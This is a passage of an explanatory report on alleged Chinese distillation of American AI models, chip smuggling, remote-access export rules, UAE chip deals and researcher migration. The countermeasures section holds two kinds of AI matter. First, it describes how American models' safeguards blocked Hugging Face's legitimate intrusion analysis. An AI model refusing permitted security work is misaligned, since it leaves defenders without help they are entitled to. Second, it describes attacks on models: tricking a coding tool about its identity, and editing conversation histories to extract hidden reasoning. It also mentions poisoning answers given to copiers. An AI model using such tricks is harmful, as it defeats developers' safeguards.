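On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six China-based AI companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and switched automatically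 to another route when a provider blocked one. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which could explain why the list includes models newer than the original R1, but not why it includes models released after mid-2025. The models that Moonshot allegedly used include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on. These problems do not refute the central accusation, which Anthropic's account independently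 supports for three of the six companies, but they make the advisory a less reliable guide to what each model learned from which other model.

### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). On 9 September, the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

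The comparison with American companies leaves out whether the developer permits distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distill it, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. In the remarks Xinhua reported, the ministry also did not address the fraudulent accounts.

The companies have said much less. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model might have contained some AI-written text. That denial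 does not cover Claude or later models.

### State direction or commercial copying

Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's product plans. Outsiders cannot inspect the records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. Its evidence, if accurate, points only to companies that were building products. Google Threat Intelligence Group also blamed private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on its models by government-backed hackers.

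The savings alone are reason enough for a company to copy a model through queries. If each of the 16 million exchanges had returned 2,000 tokens, the answers would have totaled 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 price for output from its mid-range models, they would have cost about $480,000, compared with RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4.

AsiaOne reports that the Chinese government documents Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to copy American models. American developers also use distillation, so promoting it is weak evidence that the state directed the copying. DeepSeek did serve state policy in one part of its campaign, when it asked Claude for censor-friendly answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. But Chinese law requires AI services to respect political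 limits, so a private company needs such data to stay in business.

The agencies alleged only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which amounts to an allegation of toleration. The allegation is stronger for campaigns since spring 2026 than for earlier ones, because the United States has now complained to Beijing directly. In April the State Department sent a formal message, according to Just Security, and in July Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese officials therefore know of the accusations, though they may not accept that the conduct is wrong.

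### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Distillation itself is ordinary practice. Academics often distill commercial models for research, and Toner says developers largely accept this if the result will not compete with them. The accused companies are in a much worse position if they used false accounts to get into a service that was closed to them and then built rival products, which would be a clear breach of contract.

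The law is unsettled on whether copying a model through queries is also theft. A trade secret has to be secret, but a developer sells its model's answers to any paying customer. The trade secret claim is stronger for reasoning that the developer hides, or if the copying recreates a competitor's training data, which Toner thinks might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Copyright gives developers limited help because American law does not protect text that no human wrote, and OpenAI's terms give the customer ownership of the output. Lohn told the congressional commission that it was uncertain whether the laws on hacking, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibited adversarial distillation. Just Security suggests that the hacking law may fit best, since the accused used fraudulent credentials, but notes that people in China would be hard to prosecute.

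American developers trained their own models on text gathered from the internet, often without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's description of distillation as intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position". The developers' past conduct weakens the claim that learning from other people's output is theft in itself, though it does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

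### How much of the Chinese models' quality it explains

The three American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

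Some of those who doubt distillation's importance have little reason to defend Chinese companies. Uren reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in July that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Toner considers it unlikely to be the main factor.

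The amount of copied text does not show how much it helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude, at 2,000 tokens each, would come to 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 per cent of that total. But developers use this kind of data late in training, and the Stanford experiment suggests that a thousand good examples can make a large difference at that stage. The count of exchanges also covers only accounts that Anthropic found and attributed to DeepSeek, and only on Anthropic's own service.

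The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Those exclusions could explain much of the low figure even if DeepSeek copied nothing.

The effects of making copying harder are better evidence of how much a developer depends on it. In November 2026 Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on more effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.AI does depend on distillation, though the claim rests on one anonymous source. That same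 month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI can still improve its models through its own engineering while the safeguards hold back its largest one.

### Countermeasures and their costs to honest users

Developers can begin by checking who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most often. Honest students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves, but resellers can open new accounts when they lose old ones.

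Detection depends on patterns across many accounts, because a single prompt asking for expert data analysis looks innocent. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. The three agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but some legitimate businesses do this when they process large batches of documents. If a detector flagged one honest account in a thousand, a service with 50 million accounts would flag 50,000 innocent customers, about twice the number of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found.

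False alarms matter more if the company responds in secret, because a customer who unknowingly receives a worse answer may rely on it, while one who loses an account can appeal. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copiers gain less from training on them. Google says it has defences that can make a student model worse. Lohn notes that the Claude Code source code that Anthropic accidentally exposed in March contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product.

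Developers can also reveal less of a model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which copiers had apparently done to draw out hidden reasoning. Programmers also edit histories for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. When a developer hides the reasoning, its customers lose a way of checking how the model reached an answer.

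Companies that share their findings can recognise a campaign spread over several services. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. Just Security calls on the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to declare such narrow sharing lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Sharing would burden customers less than most other measures if the companies exchanged technical signs of fraud but not the content of conversations.

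The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would require the government to identify foreign entities that copy American models, and those who supply their accounts, within 180 days and publish a list of them. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April 2026, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Officials would decide whether to restrict exports to the listed companies, and the president could freeze their assets. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, has proposed making it a crime to deliberately distill a model in breach of its terms. Unless such a law exempted research, a company could expose academics to prosecution just by rewriting its terms. By mid-October the government had placed no Chinese developer under export restrictions for distillation, Zhou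 reported, although Z.AI had been under them since January 2025 for other reasons.

Sanctions would also affect Americans who use Chinese open-weight models lawfully. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed developers, and businesses with products built on Chinese models might no longer know whether they could keep using them. In July, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, needed to analyse an intrusion that had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. The analysis took hours, and the company said it would usually take days.

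## Chips, rented computing and investment deals

A developer that copies a rival's model through queries still needs chips to train its own version and serve it to customers, and Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology, including nearly all of Nvidia's. A company under these controls can buy smuggled chips or rent chips in another country. A rich government on good terms with Washington can instead offer investment in exchange for licences.

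Intelligence services are less visible in the trade in chips and rented computing than in the theft of secrets. Traders and data-centre owners can make enough money from it to need no official encouragement.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling usually involves a buyer in China, an intermediary in a country where the sale is lawful, and a supplier that sells to the intermediary. The intermediary says it will use the chips itself, then ships them to the buyer. Sending them to China without a licence breaks American law even if the shipment starts in Malaysia. A supplier generally commits a crime only if it knew where the chips were going.

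In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over servers worth about $2.5 billion sold to a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the three had set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but did not say how many had been convicted.

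Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled to China vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), from AIAIAI.FYI, gives a much larger figure, citing data from the chip research company of the same name that shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

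Some advanced chips can now be exported lawfully to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued in January, lets officials consider licence applications for chips such as the H200 case by case. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must also check that nobody unauthorised can use the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits, so smugglers still have a market for them.

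An analysis of six years of procurement records by the data company Wirescreen suggests that the Chinese army openly tried to obtain restricted chips, according to the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the army does not rely on his company's products. Both could be true if the army sought the chips but did not receive them.

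*Megaspeed Executives Had Contact With China's Spy Agency, NYT Says* (Kurunç, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security gave the ministry the further task of helping China overcome foreign limits on key technologies, above all AI. This makes official help for smugglers more plausible, but the best-known criminal cases describe people working for profit. American agencies also use covert methods. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments.

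### Renting chips in another country

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Except for certain purposes, a Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. In May 2025 the bureau warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

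The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives containing 4.8 petabytes of data, and had used about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data centre there to train a model. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have taken months and might have attracted attention.

An intelligence service could rent chips through a company registered in a third country, and the data-centre owner might never learn who the real customer was. But the service's data would be on the owner's machines, and the owner might cooperate with a rival service.

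### What Megaspeed did

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of smuggling chips and of renting them to Chinese customers. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, founded it in 2023 after a career in private equity and television, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026). She is not related to Jensen Huang. The company was previously the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, one of China's largest video game companies. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company called Huang Le Ltd months after Washington restricted chip exports.

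Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. In June 2024 it was set to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reported that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had ties to China.

Tom Cotton, chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee, repeated several of the newspaper's findings in a letter his office published in October 2025. Megaspeed had obtained chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under American sanctions. Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The unopened boxes could mean that someone planned to ship the chips elsewhere, or that the data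 centre was behind schedule. Buying through the subsidiary was not necessarily illegal, because at the time sanctions on a Chinese company did not automatically cover the companies it owned.

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Crypto News Navigator reported that investigators also found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site working on restricted Nvidia chips. Singapore police had detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but later released her. Malaysia's trade ministry said it had no clear evidence of violations.

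Nvidia's Blackwell chips turned up in late November 2026 at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*. Their presence there is stronger evidence that restricted chips reached China than empty offices are, but it does not by itself establish that Megaspeed sent them.

Whether Megaspeed shipped chips or rented out access to them matters for any prosecution. If it sent restricted chips to Shanghai without a licence, it broke American export rules. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access, which was generally lawful before November 2026.

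### The investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, identified in the statement as the company's chief executive. In his letter, Cotton gave that title to James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

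Unnamed officials have questioned how the Commerce Department handled the Megaspeed case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

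On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Officials will normally refuse these licences. They cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that officials did not say any diversion had occurred.

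Under the listing, American companies need government permission to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Since Nvidia had stopped selling to it 17 months earlier, the listing mainly affects other suppliers. Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has. It has denied wrongdoing and said that it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). As of 1 December, no charges or court filings were public.

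### Alice Huang's access to Nvidia's chief executive

US officials believe that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset. The New York Times reported in November that she had been in contact with an officer of China's spy agency from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. By then she had known Jensen Huang for at least a year. At the June 2024 gathering in Taipei, she stood next to him as he entertained major Asian customers. He has since acknowledged a relationship with her.

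Someone so close to Nvidia's chief executive might learn which customers would receive scarce chips, what the company planned to sell next, or what American officials had told him privately. Nobody has published evidence that she obtained such information or passed it on. The reported contacts with the officer began about two years after Megaspeed was founded and only shortly before Nvidia stopped selling to it, so they are weak evidence of who was behind Megaspeed's earlier purchases.

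On 8 December the New York Times reported, again citing American officials, that several other current and former Megaspeed executives had been in contact with the agency. Some may have been assets, and the officials described Alice Huang's business partner, Kang Wei, as one. They did not disclose what the executives and the agency had discussed. Analysts are still examining whether Megaspeed was set up to obtain chips for Chinese companies, but they have found no evidence that the agency created it as a front, according to Kurunç. If the reports are accurate, the agency may have taken an interest in an existing business.

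On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe broadly confirmed Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence. He cited the laws that require all Chinese citizens to help the spy services, but those laws are not evidence of what she herself did. Ratcliffe may have other evidence that he cannot publish.

On 9 November, China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation a groundless smear, according to Sputnik's *美商务部与司法部：英伟达曾将Megaspeed列入禁售名单* (2026). Alice Huang was by then living in Beijing with security officials' knowledge, a source told The Business Times. The Justice Department is also investigating whether she broke American laws on foreign agents, according to CBS News, but has not publicly charged her. Megaspeed says it is investigating the claims and cooperating with the US government.

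### Jensen Huang's testimony

Three House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang on 5 November for a private briefing on his dealings with Alice Huang and how Nvidia protected itself against foreign spies (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned a week later over his personal conduct, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

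Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors and under oath on 1 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*). In a five-page opening statement, he said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential Nvidia information. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had complied with every export control law. Because these statements describe what he knew and believed, they can be sincere even if investigators later prove that chips were diverted.

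He added that he had not thought she was a spy and that the government had never given him a "defensive" briefing, in which counterintelligence officers warn someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. If officers already suspected her while she was meeting him, they left him unable to take precautions by not warning him.

The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). Representative Michael McCaul, also a Republican, called Huang's alleged conduct "borderline espionage". Prosecutors are not publicly known to have accused Huang of an offence. He also appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to The Intellectualist's *U.S. Intelligence Links Multiple Nvidia Customer Executives to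 China's Spy Agency* (2026).

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips at the height of the Nvidia scandal. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November, while the public could still comment. The bureau said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

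An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. Officials will decide on applications case by case. The data centre's owner also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Owners who already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

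An amount is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the bureau introduced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For one chip, the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add calculations that a chip can theoretically perform each second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and officials use whichever size gives the highest result. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200, which has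 a TPP of about 36,000.

A customer with 760 H100s can still train a substantial model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same calculating speed but slower connections between chips. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. The Chinese engineers in Malaysia would have needed far more computing power than the limit allows, about 38 million TPP if each of their 300 servers held the usual eight H100s.

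The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one unit. An owner cannot avoid the rule by placing 700 H100s for a Chinese customer in each of two linked data centres, because the combined 1,400 chips exceed the limit.

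The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent more than the threshold amount of computing to a Chinese customer. Officials can add countries to the list, and have threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The rule also abolished the export classification for model weights.

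### Objections and enforcement

Data-centre owners now have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer and what its computers are for. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on export controls, expects industry to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the 19 January 2027 deadline. The firm also disputes what the bureau says in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Its objection has some force because the bureau had told the industry for years that selling computing power was not an export.

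The rule's early costs appear large. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, although some delayed contracts may resume with a licence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent much of his statement to Congress arguing against tighter chip controls. The company has long said that restrictions help Chinese competitors such as Huawei by leaving them customers who would otherwise buy American products. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally.

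Enforcement will be difficult because inspectors can count the chips in a building but cannot see who is using them. The case against an exporter depends on what it knew, so a dishonest customer has a reason to hide its Chinese parent behind other companies. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected owners. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run finished models or produce training data. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and make more use of foreign data centres to serve customers.

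Few officials are available to carry out checks. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that the bureau had a single export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres under the rule, but that scrutiny depends heavily on self-reporting by exporters and owners.

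Data centres inside the United States are a more obvious gap. The Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips there under both President Biden and President Trump, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The new rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Chinese customer gets the same computing power either way, although American officials can inspect a data centre or order it to close an account more easily in the United States than in Malaysia.

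### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has obtained advanced chips by agreement with the US government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president, is the UAE's national security adviser and oversees much of its intelligence work. He also chairs G42, the country's leading AI company, and MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the state investor Mubadala set up in 2024.

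MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It was an original backer of Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build data centres in the United States, and in February 2026 it helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. In a 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that taking Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that the company would find it hard to stay at the frontier without it.

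Foreign investment of this kind is lawful. A US government committee can review a foreign stake that brings control, a board seat or access to unpublished technical information, but generally not a passive minority stake. No public evidence shows that MGX has received model weights or algorithmic secrets from these companies. An investor may still learn about the companies' finances and plans, and a company that hopes for more money has a reason to keep the investor happy.

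The chip agreements developed over the Biden and Trump administrations. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each allowance is more than 100 times the new rule's threshold for total processing performance (TPP).

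Supporters argue that the UAE has the money and electricity that American companies need, and would turn to Huawei if Washington refused. American companies would operate most of the computers, which would give the United States influence over how the country uses them. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that smuggling was easy to detect in such places because server racks are large and an inspector can count them. Counting racks is a good way to detect physical diversion, but it does not prevent Chinese companies from using the computers remotely.

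Critics do not trust G42 to deny China access. In January 2024 the chairman of the House's China committee asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company, alleging that it worked with Chinese military companies and intelligence services. G42 rejected the allegations. Another concern is the UAE's own spying. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, was a surveillance tool for the Emirati government. The app's makers denied this. The campus would also put a large share of advanced computing near a potential war zone. In March 2026 drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE during the war with Iran.

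Critics also see a conflict of interest in Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before the president's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The White House denied any conflict, and the newspaper did not establish that the purchase influenced the chip agreements.

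The November rule's five countries do not include the UAE because its imports of advanced chips already needed a licence. The data-centre requirement also applies there, so G42 legally needs Washington's approval to rent a Chinese company more than the threshold amount of computing on newly licensed chips. American officials can attach conditions to each licence and refuse the next one if G42 breaks them. That threat weakens as the UAE accumulates chips, because refusing a new shipment does not disable the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

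## Researchers who move between countries

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change countries, and most of this movement is lawful. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI model research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Later that year Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, another Chinese technology company, which made him its chief AI scientist. Neither Google nor OpenAI is publicly known to have accused its former employee of taking anything.

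### What a person carries

A stolen file describes a solution at one point in time, but an engineer who helped find that solution also knows what else the team tried, why it failed, and how to adapt the method to different chips. Suppose a developer tests 20 promising changes to its training method and keeps three. A thief who copies the finished method learns about those three, while an engineer who remembers the other 17 can save a new employer from repeating them. If each test used $1 million of computing, that would save $17 million. The engineer can also train colleagues and persuade former workmates to follow. However, an engineer's knowledge of a fast-moving field soon becomes dated, and hiring doesn't deliver a finished model.

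California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees may take their general skills to a new job but not their former employer's trade secrets, even those they have only memorized. Skills and secrets are hard to separate. Knowing how to clean training data is a skill, while the exact mixture of data behind an unreleased model is probably a secret. A former employer can rarely prove which of the two an employee shared in conversation with new colleagues.

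A researcher can reach the same foreign laboratory through ordinary migration, state recruitment or covert poaching. In ordinary migration, the researcher chooses a job, a university or a place to live, and the government does little more than issue a visa. In state recruitment, a government or a body it funds looks for researchers abroad and offers them money or positions, often openly. Covert poaching relies on concealment, such as a false name, a shell company that hides the real employer, or a secret payment for the old employer's documents. Conference records and published career histories show who moved, but not who paid them or what they took with them.

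### Where leading AI researchers study and work

The best data on these flows come from NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning that rejects most of the papers submitted to it. In 2020 MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, began to trace where the authors of accepted papers had studied and where they worked. It treated the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. MacroPolo has since closed, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

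| Conference | Papers accepted | Authors with a first degree from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 1,428 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 2,671 | 46–47% | 27–28% | 42–46% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,823 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The figures for 2022 are ranges because the Carnegie Endowment's publications differ slightly for that year. Gaps of a few points therefore mean little, but the move towards China is much larger. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a similar finding by The Economist, that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China.

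The three samples are not strictly comparable. The 2019 study covered 675 authors. For 2025, Ma and Yang covered 10,280, about 40 per cent of the total, by using AI tools to process career histories that researchers had entered on the conference's submission site. Authors who left their histories incomplete may differ from the rest. The number of accepted papers quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, so the smaller American share does not mean that fewer researchers work in the United States. Because the leading American developers publish little of their best work, a count of conference authors probably understates how many strong researchers they employ. The top-ranked institution was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025.

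China gained mainly because more of its graduates stayed at home. Among authors with a first degree from China, 37 per cent worked or studied there in 2019, while 57 per cent worked there in 2022 and 69 per cent in 2025. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma said that pay at Chinese AI companies had become "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them.

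In the study, 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees work in the United States for every researcher with an American first degree who works in China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) both misread this ratio as a comparison of moves in each direction. An engineer with a Chinese first degree who returns to China after a doctorate in California is not counted on either side. The ratio has fallen from 46 to 1 in 2022, but China still attracts very few researchers with American first degrees.

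Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match, within rounding, the number of researchers in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they reflect moves made over whole careers rather than during 2025 alone.

### How many have gone back

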